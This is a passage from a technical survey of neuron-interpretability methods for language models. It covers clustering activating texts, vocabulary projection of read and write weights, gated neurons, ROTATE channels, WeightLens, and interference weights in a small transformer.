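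1. **Sampling.** The program sorts the texts into 20 bins by the feature's highest activation in each, and draws 100 texts. A text in a bin of $n$ texts has the weight $1/n^{0.9}$. Suppose 10,000 texts have weak activations and 10 have strong ones. On the first draw, each strong text is about 500 times as likely to come up as each weak one, but the weak bin as a whole is still twice as likely.
2. **Masking.** For each earlier token $s$ and each attention head, the program computes $A_{ts}\,(r \cdot W_O W_V\, x_s)$, where $r$ is now the vector that the feature reads with. This is the product of weights from the first section, applied to the residual stream at $s$ and multiplied by the attention in that text. The program keeps the tokens with unusually large contributions, along with the activating token, and masks the rest.
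3. **Clustering.** For each text, the program lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. It compares two lists by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in both lists together. If one text has four contributors and another has five, and three are the same, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups texts that have enough close neighbours and leaves the others as outliers. (The paper's appendix names a variant, HDBSCAN, instead.)
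4. **Describing.** A language model describes each cluster from the masked texts and then merges the descriptions into one.

The masked texts from step 2 could be drawn as a token graph, with an edge from each remaining context token to the activating token. These texts can reveal patterns that are hard to see from the activating tokens alone. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on many different words with no clear theme. After masking, the remaining words are mostly ones like "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned. However, by layer 12, the vector at "the" contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions, so the method may attribute to "the" information that came from another word.

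Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared CircuitLens with MaxAct*, a method that gives a language model 15 of a feature's 1,000 strongest examples. A language model helped to score the descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on text that fits the description than on other text, and purity measures whether it is active only on text that fits. These are averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B:

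| Method | Examples | Tokens searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | whole range | 24 million | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens | strongest | 2.3 billion | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | strongest | 2.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

With the same text and only strong examples, CircuitLens gives much clearer descriptions than MaxAct*, which is good evidence that masking and clustering help when combined. The table doesn't show that sampling the whole range helps. The whole-range version has the lowest scores, but it also used about a hundredth of the text, so the effect of the sampling can't be separated from that of the smaller collection. A version that adds output tokens and tokens from WeightLens, a companion method based on weights, reached a clarity of 0.51 on the small collection.

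The paper tests only transcoder features. It describes using the strongest examples as sensible for ordinary neurons, whose activations are often noisy. Whole-range sampling may therefore be less useful for the neurons in a token graph, though this would need testing.

### Sorting the examples by meaning

A simpler way to handle a neuron that responds to several patterns is to group its texts by topic. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and divides the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster. The excerpts are ranked by the neuron's mean activation over up to 512 tokens, so an excerpt in which the neuron fires strongly only on a single "bank" could easily be left out of the sample.

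Kopf and colleagues score a description by how often the neuron is more active on text that fits it than on unrelated text, so 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes only one. This comparison favors the new method because it gets five attempts. When the clusters were filled with random sentences, the best of the five still scored 0.68, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.68 is a fairer measure of what the method found. The average over all five descriptions was 0.65, about the same as the older method's single description. For Llama 3.1 8B, that average was 0.52, barely above chance.

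*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also sorts by meaning, but it clusters pieces of explanations instead of the texts. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations of a neuron's top examples and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python comments". A clustering algorithm groups the conditions by meaning and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen condition for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and the program keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Any pattern that GPT-4o misses at the start is unlikely to turn up later.

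The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another language model predicts from the explanation. Liu and colleagues tested 200 of the most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the explanations raised the correlation by about 0.05 in Llama, by 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma and by about 0.10 in Qwen. In layer 5 of Llama, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. Some gain is expected because the rewriting step selects explanations by the same kind of score. Feldhus and Kopf also note that it is hard to know whether a high score reflects a good explanation or a predicting model that is good at guessing patterns.

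These gains don't show whether the clustering helps, because both versions used the same clusters. The only comparison with another method consists of examples. One is a Llama neuron that the older method describes as responding to certain US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gives it three meanings, which are the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. Each meaning includes the one before it, so they look more like three attempts at one description than three separate meanings. The reported averages of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama are probably too high for the same reason.

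### Why meaning and cause can disagree

Clustering by cause, as in CircuitLens, assumes that if two different concepts activate the same unit, they do so through different units earlier in the network. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption for image models. Clustering by meaning doesn't need it, but ignores how the activation came about, so the two methods can divide the same texts differently.

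Clustering texts by meaning and clustering them by cause differ most clearly for a sense-blind neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on "bank" in any sense because nearly all of its input comes from that word's embedding. Clustering by meaning would separate the texts about loans from those about rivers, wrongly suggesting that the neuron has two meanings. Clustering by cause would correctly put all the texts in one group, because the same input produced each activation. Such a disagreement could therefore help identify sense-blind neurons. None of these studies tried this on words with labelled senses, though the experiment would be fairly easy.

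Clustering by cause can also split a single meaning. One Gemma feature fires on colour words, mostly in descriptions of clothes. At its standard setting, CircuitLens puts white clothes in one cluster and green or black boxes and bags in another, and treats a grey mouse as an outlier. All of these texts share earlier features for colours and materials, and a slightly looser setting puts them in one cluster. Golimblevskaia and colleagues accept that a single cluster gives the clearer interpretation here. The average of 4.5 clusters per feature that they found in layer 7 therefore shouldn't be taken as the number of meanings.

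Irrelevant content in a neuron's top examples can interfere with clustering them by meaning. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) studied an image neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contained aeroplanes or boats. When they compared images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer, these extra objects made similar cases look different. Comparing how much earlier units contributed to this one neuron largely avoided the problem. Vectors for whole texts have the same weakness, and in a left-to-right model the words after the activating token are also irrelevant to its activation.

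Dreyer and colleagues got slightly better clusters still from a separate vision model that saw only the relevant part of each image. They judged clusters by visual similarity, which favours that approach, but the result suggests that masking irrelevant tokens and then clustering the rest by meaning could be a compromise for text.

Clustering by cause can also put two concepts in a single cluster if both act through the same ambiguous earlier units. CircuitLens treats each text's attention weights as fixed, so it misses any effect "loan" has on where a head attends.

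### Grouping neurons by shared tokens

An experiment from an online forum grouped neurons instead of texts. Its graph had both neurons and tokens as nodes, so it covered many neurons at once, unlike a token graph. The edges came from an attempt to measure how important each feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL was in a given context. The contexts were initially about 1,200 factual statements, according to *progress report 2*.

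The author converted this into a graph of neurons alone, where two neurons have an edge if they share a token. A shared token counts for less if it is linked to many neurons, so a token with three neurons adds 1/2 to the edge between each pair, while a token with eleven adds only 1/10. This step ignores the measured strength of the link between a neuron and a token. The author then used the Louvain algorithm to look for communities, which are groups of neurons with more connections among themselves than one would expect by chance. Finally, the author added up the original edge strengths to see which tokens went with each community.

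This work was exploratory and barely tested. The author was not confident that the code for measuring importance was correct, and no one else had checked it. The work included no comparison with shuffled edges, even though the Louvain algorithm can find communities in a random graph. The author listed more data and a different clustering method as next steps, and in *progress report 5 tying it together* still hoped to return to the clustering. Because the input was only factual statements, the communities might reflect the topics of those statements more than any lasting organisation of the neurons.

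## Building a graph from weights

A graph built from activations depends on which texts the researcher runs through the model. A neuron's weights are the same for every text, so a graph built from them avoids this problem. The basic calculation, vocabulary projection, scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the token's vector with a weight vector. It produces a scored list of tokens, not a graph, and takes very little computing. *Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) scored all 128,256 tokens for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in less than eight seconds.

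### Two lists for one neuron

A plain neuron has read weights $r$ and write weights $w$. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $u_t$ is its unembedding vector, the token has two scores:

$$\text{read score} = r \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{write score} = w \cdot u_t$$

Let the rows of $E$ be the token embeddings and the rows of $U$ the unembedding vectors. Then $Er$ gives the read scores for the whole vocabulary, and $Uw$ gives the write scores. A high read score means the token should raise the neuron's pre-activation at its own position. A high write score means the neuron raises the token's logit whenever its activation is positive.

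This example uses invented vectors with two entries each (real ones have hundreds or thousands). The neuron has $r = (2, 1)$ and $w = (1, -1)$.

| Token | List | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | read | (4, 3) | 2×4 + 1×3 = 11 |
| river | read | (0, 5) | 2×0 + 1×5 = 5 |
| loan | read | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 |
| account | write | (3, 1) | 1×3 − 1×1 = 2 |
| shore | write | (1, 4) | 1×1 − 1×4 = −3 |

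According to these scores, the neuron fires most strongly on "bank", makes "account" more probable as the next word and makes "shore" less probable. The scores for "river" and "loan" describe how the neuron responds to those words themselves. They don't show how an earlier "loan" would affect the neuron at "bank", because that effect passes through attention. The read list can therefore provide candidate activating tokens for a token graph, but not context tokens. A later section covers ways to find context tokens, such as the method that *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) applies to the first layer of GPT-2 small.

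### What normalisation changes

Raw read scores favour tokens with long embeddings. The embeddings of "bank" and "river" have length 5, and that of "loan" has length 2. If the model scales every vector to length 1 before it reaches the neuron, the scores become 2.2 for "bank", 1.0 for "river" and 2.0 for "loan", which moves "loan" above "river". Normalisation in a real model is more complicated, but it also removes most of the difference in length.

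The write scores need a correction too, because the model normalises the final vector before unembedding it. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) subtracts the mean from the write vector and multiplies it by the final normalisation's learned scale before projecting it. Even with this correction, the write list covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. In a 405-million-parameter model that Oh, Ahn and Yu trained, most neurons acted through neurons in later layers. Few had a visible direct effect on the logits, and most of those were in the last layers. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats a projection as an approximation of what the final layer could decode from a vector.

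### What a gate changes

A gated neuron has two read vectors, so each token has two read scores. Suppose the invented neuron is gated, with $r$ as its linear input and a gate vector $g = (1, -1)$. With the embeddings scaled to length 1, the results are:

| Token | Gate score | Linear input score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| loan | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| river | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.27 |

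"Bank" still has the highest score on the linear input, but its gate score is close to zero, so the neuron barely responds to it. The strongest activation is now on "loan", so the list for $r$ alone doesn't identify the word that activates the neuron most.

The four sign combinations can go with very different texts, as they do for the "again" neuron from the first section. Gerstner and Schütze collected these examples with GLUScope:

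| Gate | Linear input | Activation | Typical texts for this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, up to 3.48 | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | negative, down to −5.12 | the next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | weakly negative | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | weakly positive, at most 1.58 | "again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |

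The activations in the last row are small because Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would leave out the texts that are easiest to interpret.

The same neuron appears in the 2025 paper by Gerstner and Schütze, with the signs of its linear input and write vector reversed. In the paper, the two read vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.72, whereas GLUScope describes them as highly similar, and the activations that are negative in GLUScope are positive. The reversal does not change the neuron's behaviour, but it matters when comparing lists from the two tools.

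In most gated neurons, the two read vectors are nearly perpendicular, but they may still detect the same thing. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are perpendicular but each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron with these read vectors has a large positive activation only if both entries of its input are positive. If both read vectors were $(1, 0)$, a positive first entry would be enough. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise. A token high on both read vectors' lists is therefore a much better candidate for a weight-based graph than a token high on only one.

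### Why the read list weakens with depth

In the first layer, a neuron's input is the token's embedding plus whatever the position and the first attention heads have added. The embedding is a large part of that input, so $r \cdot e_t$ is a reasonable guide. By layer 20, the input also includes the output of 20 earlier layers, some of which may have removed parts of the embedding. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that the first two layers of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design largely erase the token's original embedding and store its identity in other directions.

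Oskin therefore replaces the embeddings with a separate table for each layer. To make an entry, he puts a token at a fixed position in many contexts and averages the vectors that reach the layer's feed-forward part. The dot product of $r$ with this average is the token's new read score. Building the table requires running the model on text, so the scores no longer come from the weights alone.

The choice of table matters. Oskin tested whether what one component writes predicts what a later component receives. The correlation was −0.02 when he scored the writer with the unembedding and the reader with its own layer's table, but 0.28 when he used the reader's table for both. A weight-based graph could therefore miss a real connection because it scores the two components with different tables.

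Even with the right table, only the top of the list is reliable. Oskin reports 58.9% agreement between the eight tokens with the highest scores and the eight that activate a neuron most strongly, about 37 times chance. Further down the list, agreement falls below chance. The likely reason is GELU, which is lowest at a pre-activation of about −0.75 and rises back towards zero below that. A token with a very negative score can therefore have a higher activation than one with a mildly negative score. When Oskin trained models with activation functions that never decrease, such as the sigmoid, agreement stayed high throughout the list.

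Readable weights are not a sign of a good model, either. Three of Oskin's eight training runs failed, and the failed models scored higher on a related measure of agreement (41 to 49) than the successful ones (34 to 38).

In late layers, the residual stream increasingly represents the model's prediction of the next token, so researchers often compare read vectors with the unembedding instead of the embedding. A high score can then mean that a neuron responds to the prediction of a token rather than to the token itself. Gerstner and Schütze found an OLMo-7B neuron whose read vectors match "review". It fires most strongly where a review is about to begin, such as the line break after the description of an e-book. Another neuron matches "well" and fires on "Oh", where "Oh, well" would make sense. In a token graph, the activating tokens would be the line break and "Oh", but the projection identifies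 neither. In models such as Gemma, where the embedding and unembedding are the same table, the score alone doesn't distinguish a neuron that responds to a word from one that responds to the prediction of that word.

Davies also projects read weights through the unembedding, using only the linear input. One neuron in layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B has "dog" as its top token, along with "puppy" and words for "dog" in other languages. Davies then fixes the neuron at a range of values while the model completes "My favourite animal is". The probability of "dog" rises from zero at strongly negative values to over 0.9 at strongly positive ones. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the output, but the experiment tests the effect of the neuron's write weights, and the token list came from its read weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the neuron fires on "dog" or when "dog" is expected.

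The read vector of the "California" neuron in the last layer also matches the word, but the probability of "California" rose to almost 1 when Davies fixed the neuron at a strongly negative value. Perhaps its write vector points away from "California", or the gate was slightly negative and reversed the sign. The read list can't distinguish between these explanations. It can also miss narrower concepts. For example, a search for "Dumbledore" found a neuron for "wizard" instead.

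### Which layers line up with the vocabulary

Some neurons' write lists make immediate sense, while others look random. A 2025 forum post, *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, gives examples from layer 13 (of 16, numbered from 0). One neuron's top five tokens are four spellings of "coming" and the word "Up", with a highest score of 0.312. Another's are "hazi", "unders", "Lak", "OK" and "igrants", with a highest score of 0.080. The post uses this highest score, ignoring its sign, to measure how well a neuron aligns with the vocabulary. Most neurons in layer 13 score low, with a long tail of high scores, and most of the high-scoring neurons across the whole model are in later layers.

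This measure has a weakness, which is that a longer write vector produces higher scores even if it points in the same direction. Some of the difference between layers could therefore come from length. Kurtosis avoids this problem. If $z_t$ is a token's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary, then

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \operatorname{mean}_t\left[\left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

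Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. Kurtosis raises each deviation to the fourth power, so a token five standard deviations from the mean adds 625 times as much to the average as a token one standard deviation away. High kurtosis therefore means that a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest add little to the average.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tracked the kurtosis of write lists during the training of OLMo-2 7B. The median started near zero, rose sharply early in training, and by the end was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Other model families had a similar pattern. This broadly supports the forum post and also suggests that the middle layers are worth examining.

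*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses skew to distinguish neurons that promote a few tokens from neurons that suppress them, which kurtosis can't do. Skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. When a gated neuron's activation is negative, though, it suppresses the tokens with high scores and promotes those with low scores.

### Splitting a neuron into channels

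A polysemantic neuron may have a random-looking list because its weight vector is a mixture of several meaningful directions. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate these directions with a method called ROTATE, which is based on the idea that a direction with a single meaning should have high kurtosis. As evidence, they cite neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

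Let $q$ be any one of a neuron's weight vectors. ROTATE looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\left(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\right) + 1 - \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest is the cosine distance between $v$ and $q$, which keeps the search from drifting to some sharply peaked direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. To keep the length fixed, the method computes $v$ as a reflection of $q$:

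$$v = q - 2\,\frac{h \cdot q}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

It starts with a random $h$ and improves it by gradient descent. The transformation is technically a reflection, not a rotation, but combining two reflections into a true rotation worked no better.

Each search produces one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. Searching again from a new random start tends to find the same channel, so they first mask the tokens with extreme scores in the channel just found. They repeat this 50 times for each weight vector. From the outset, they also mask "glitch tokens", which the model rarely saw in training and whose unusually long or short vectors would otherwise attract the search. Four complete runs on the same 50 neurons gave very similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

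In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own list, so the channels do more than divide up that list. Avrahamy and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the method finds tokens that ordinary projection misses. But the median rank of these top tokens was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to what random tokens would give. The claim that the channels belong to the neuron therefore depends on tests of the neuron's behaviour.

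Their most detailed example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. The paper illustrates four of its gate channels, and describes their content as time markers such as "until", words for negation and polarity such as "negative", and tokens from the programming of graphical interfaces. The linear input and write vector have channels of their own, which help explain the neuron's two signs:

- **Positive activations** occur in technical text about negation or comparison, such as code with minus signs. One example has an activation of 2.76. The gate channel for "negative" and a linear input channel for "negative" and "positive" both match the text. The neuron then promotes "negative", "positive", dashes and closing brackets.
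- **Negative activations** occur with delays in time. "It wasn't until 1817 that the city…" has an activation of −4.53. The gate channel for "until" matches the text, but the linear input is strongly negative. The neuron then promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

A plain list of activating tokens would mix these two behaviours. But separate channels don't have to represent separate meanings. "Wasn't" and "until" belong to different write channels here, though they often occur together in the same English construction.

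### How well the channels match behaviour

To test the gate channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one from its top 50 tokens and some texts that activate it. A language model then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel counts as faithful if the neuron's peak activation is significantly higher on the sentences that fit. To test completeness, they gave a language model a text that strongly activated the neuron and asked it to pick the matching channel's description from five options. The comparison method uses sparse autoencoder features that point in nearly the same direction as the gate vector.

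| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE, faithful | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, faithful | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random, faithful | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| ROTATE, completeness | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder, completeness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The autoencoder rows use descriptions written the same way as ROTATE's, so the comparison is fair. ROTATE clearly does better, although more than half of its channels in Gemma fail the faithfulness test. ROTATE finds channels without using text, but describing them requires text, so these scores don't measure a purely weight-based method. Cutting the neuron's own list into groups of 50 tokens did much worse, with a faithfulness of 0.10 on a smaller sample.

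A further test removes a channel from the gate vector and measures the neuron's activation again. Removing the channel that matches a text reduces the activation on that text to nearly zero, while removing other channels barely changes it. The large drop is unsurprising, because the matching channel is by definition the one with the largest dot product with the input.

To test write channels, the researchers put the neuron's write vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and counted the tokens it produced. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%, whereas removing a different channel raised it slightly. However, they had to multiply the write vector by up to 400 to get readable output. The test shows that the channels carry separable information, but not that each has a noticeable effect when the neuron fires normally.

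ROTATE is most useful for activations below the strongest. For each of 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions and compared the result with a description from an elaborate method based on top examples. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, a language model preferred ROTATE's description 63% to 69% of the time. Against a simpler method that combines top examples with ordinary projection, ROTATE was nearly tied on the top 100 texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. This fits the earlier evidence that the strongest examples leave out part of what a neuron does. But ROTATE can't find anything a neuron does in directions unrelated to the vocabulary, such as tracking position.

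### Checking each token in the model

WeightLens, the companion to CircuitLens, deals with unreliable scores by testing them. It works on transcoder features, not neurons. Each feature has an encoder vector for reading and a decoder vector for writing, so the products are computed as before. Golimblevskaia and colleagues go through the model from the first layer to the last and follow three steps for each feature.

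1. **Project.** They multiply the encoder vector by the embedding matrix and keep only tokens whose scores are extreme outliers, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They do the same with the decoder vector and the unembedding matrix to find promoted tokens.
2. **Inherit.** They take the dot product of the encoder vector with the decoder vector of every feature in earlier layers. If a connection is an outlier by at least 3 standard deviations, the feature inherits the earlier feature's tokens as candidates.
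3. **Validate.** They run each candidate input token through the model on its own and keep it only if the feature activates. There is no such check for promoted tokens.

A feature in layer 20 of Gemma shows why projection isn't enough. It fires on forms of the word "all", but the top tokens in its embedding projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. These tokens are mostly the ends of names, as in "Phnom Penh". A feature in layer 18 has "All", "all" and "ALL" among its top tokens and is very strongly connected to the layer 20 feature. In the prompt "The team completed all", it contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature, almost as much as the embedding of "all" (8.91). The layer 20 feature can therefore inherit "all" from the layer 18 feature, and validation removes "Penh" and the other tokens that don't activate it.

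WeightLens found at least one validated token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In Gemma and Llama, the share drops in the middle layers and partly recovers later. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how these two models encode position, but many features in Gemma's layer 12 also respond only to very specific contexts, which a list of single tokens can't describe.

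On about 250 features per layer, WeightLens descriptions were at least as clear as those from activation-based methods and predicted where the features would be active about as well or better. They had lower purity, meaning the features also fired on text outside the description. Features without a validated token tended to have poor activation-based descriptions too, so WeightLens may work mainly on features that are easy to describe by any method.

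Validation also makes mistakes. A Gemma feature in layer 3 fires on Python code for drawing charts and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word alone activates the chart feature, so WeightLens rejects both. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature but is unrelated to charts. The connection from "plots" may be real and need the right context, or it may be an interference weight, a useless by-product of overlapping directions. The same check would fail on an ambiguous word. If a feature fires on "bank" only after "loan", "bank" alone won't activate it, so WeightLens will reject the word.

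## Why a large weight may do nothing

Multiplying a model's weights gives a number for every pair of tokens or features. Even pairs that never occur together in text can have large numbers, so a token graph built from weights can contain a strong edge that has no effect on anything the model normally does. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a connection an interference weight. They define it as a connection through the residual stream between interpretable parts of the model that is either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their Anthropic study appears to be the first to identify specific interference weights in a trained transformer by measuring their effect on the model's loss.

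### Many connections in a narrow stream

Interference weights arise because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are things to connect. Suppose a model with a two-dimensional residual stream learns five word pairs: "Los Angeles", "Hong Kong", "Sri Lanka", "Buenos Aires" and "Monte Carlo". It gives each pair its own direction, spaced 72° apart around a circle. The first word of a pair adds a vector in that direction to the residual stream, and the second word's unembedding vector points the same way. The virtual weight between two words is the cosine of the angle between their directions.

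| From "Los" to | Angle | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Angeles | 0° | 1.00 |
| Kong, Carlo | 72° | 0.31 |
| Lanka, Aires | 144° | −0.81 |

The model needs only five of the 25 connections. The other 20 are by-products, and ten of them, with a weight of −0.81, are almost as strong as the useful ones. They do little harm, since "Angeles" still gets the highest score after "Los". But a graph of these weights would suggest that the model had learned something specific about "Los" and "Lanka".

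Real models have more dimensions, but the same limit applies. For $d$ directions of length 1 in a space with $m$ dimensions, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a lower bound on the total overlap:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \ge \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

With 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap must be at least 0.06. Each direction has 4,095 others to overlap with, so if the directions were random, its largest overlap would usually be above 0.2.

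Training puts little pressure on a model to remove an overlap between two features that are never active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two sparse autoencoder features as their overlap multiplied by how often both are active and by the average product of their activations when they are. A pair with an overlap of 0.8 that never fires together therefore has an effective interference of zero.

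Even a perfect list of features would have interference weights between them. Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* that if two layers each store features in overlapping directions, the weights between those features must overlap as well. The interference between two connections is the overlap of their sources multiplied by the overlap of their targets. If the sources overlap by 0.3 and the targets by 0.5, a connection of strength 1 adds 0.15 to the other connection.

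### Telling the two kinds apart in a toy model

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note with many caveats, considers two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the model's weights and the ideal weights it would have if it had enough dimensions. The other is based on how the loss changes when a single weight is removed. The 2026 study uses the second definition, which classifies individual weights and doesn't require knowing the ideal ones.

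One experiment compared two small networks trained from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing two training runs could therefore help identify interference, at least where the features are easy to match across runs.

Interference weights can be large, so ignoring small weights doesn't remove them all. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real models, although this overlap did not last when the network was trained to convergence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later used a toy model from the note to test a method for ranking weights by importance. Setting the lowest-ranked weights to zero brought the loss below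 that of the intact network, so some of those weights had been increasing the loss.

### Expanding a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. They replaced the feed-forward layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, then multiplied the weights together to calculate every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. These products are exact because the model has no normalisation. In most models, normalisation complicates the calculation by adding a scaling factor that depends on the text.

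This gives about 331 million virtual weights in six families. The model has four attention heads. "Token" in this table also includes the 1,024 positions, which have their own vectors.

| Family | What a weight connects | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | the current token to a possible next token | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | a feature to a possible next token | 16.8 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | an attended token to a possible next token, through one head | 83.9 |
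| Tokens→Features | the current token to a feature | 21.0 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | an attended token to a feature, through one head | 83.9 |
| QK | a pair of tokens to the attention between them, in one head | 104.9 |

A token graph for a feature would take its activating tokens from the Tokens→Features family and its context tokens from Tokens→OV→Features. The weights in the expansion can't all be independent, because the 16.8 million Tokens→Logits weights that start from a token (the other 4.2 million start from a position) are products of two tables that contain only 2.1 million numbers in total.

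### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Each virtual weight has two scores. Its effectiveness is how far it moves the model's output probabilities, whether or not it improves them. Let $a$ be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits at one position, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

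where the average runs over about 537 million tokens of training text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, it simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. If the source is the current token, $s$ is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can do almost nothing. If the target is already very improbable, raising its logit barely changes any probability.

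Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the weight improves predictions, and a negative value means that it makes them worse. For the same kind of weight, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j + p_j e^{-sw}\right)\right] + w\,\mathbb{E}\left[s\,y_j\right]$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if token $j$ really comes next and 0 otherwise. If $j$ never follows the source, the second term is always zero. For a positive weight the first term is always negative, so the weight can only do harm.

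The study's main example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appeared in capitals in the title of a scientific paper. At the token "IN", the model has to predict "E". The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" points instead at "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training text. Here are the two scores for each time "IN" occurs, with invented weights and probabilities:

| Target | Weight | Probability | How often it follows "IN" | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
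|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| utions | 3 | 0.000001 | never | 0.0000045 | −0.00000095 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 | 20% of the time | 0.08 | 0.065 |

The weight to "utions" is three times as large but about 18,000 times less effective. In the real model, it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and put "T" first and "E" second. The rest of the top group were also plausible endings in capitals.

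Other parts of the model produced odd suggestions too. The current token and its position together most favoured "Mrs", attention favoured "ely", and the feed-forward layer favoured "ATION". All three gave "E" a fairly high score, so it had the highest total when the model added the scores. A single large weight is therefore a poor guide to what the model will predict, even when it is active.

### When the largest weights are informative

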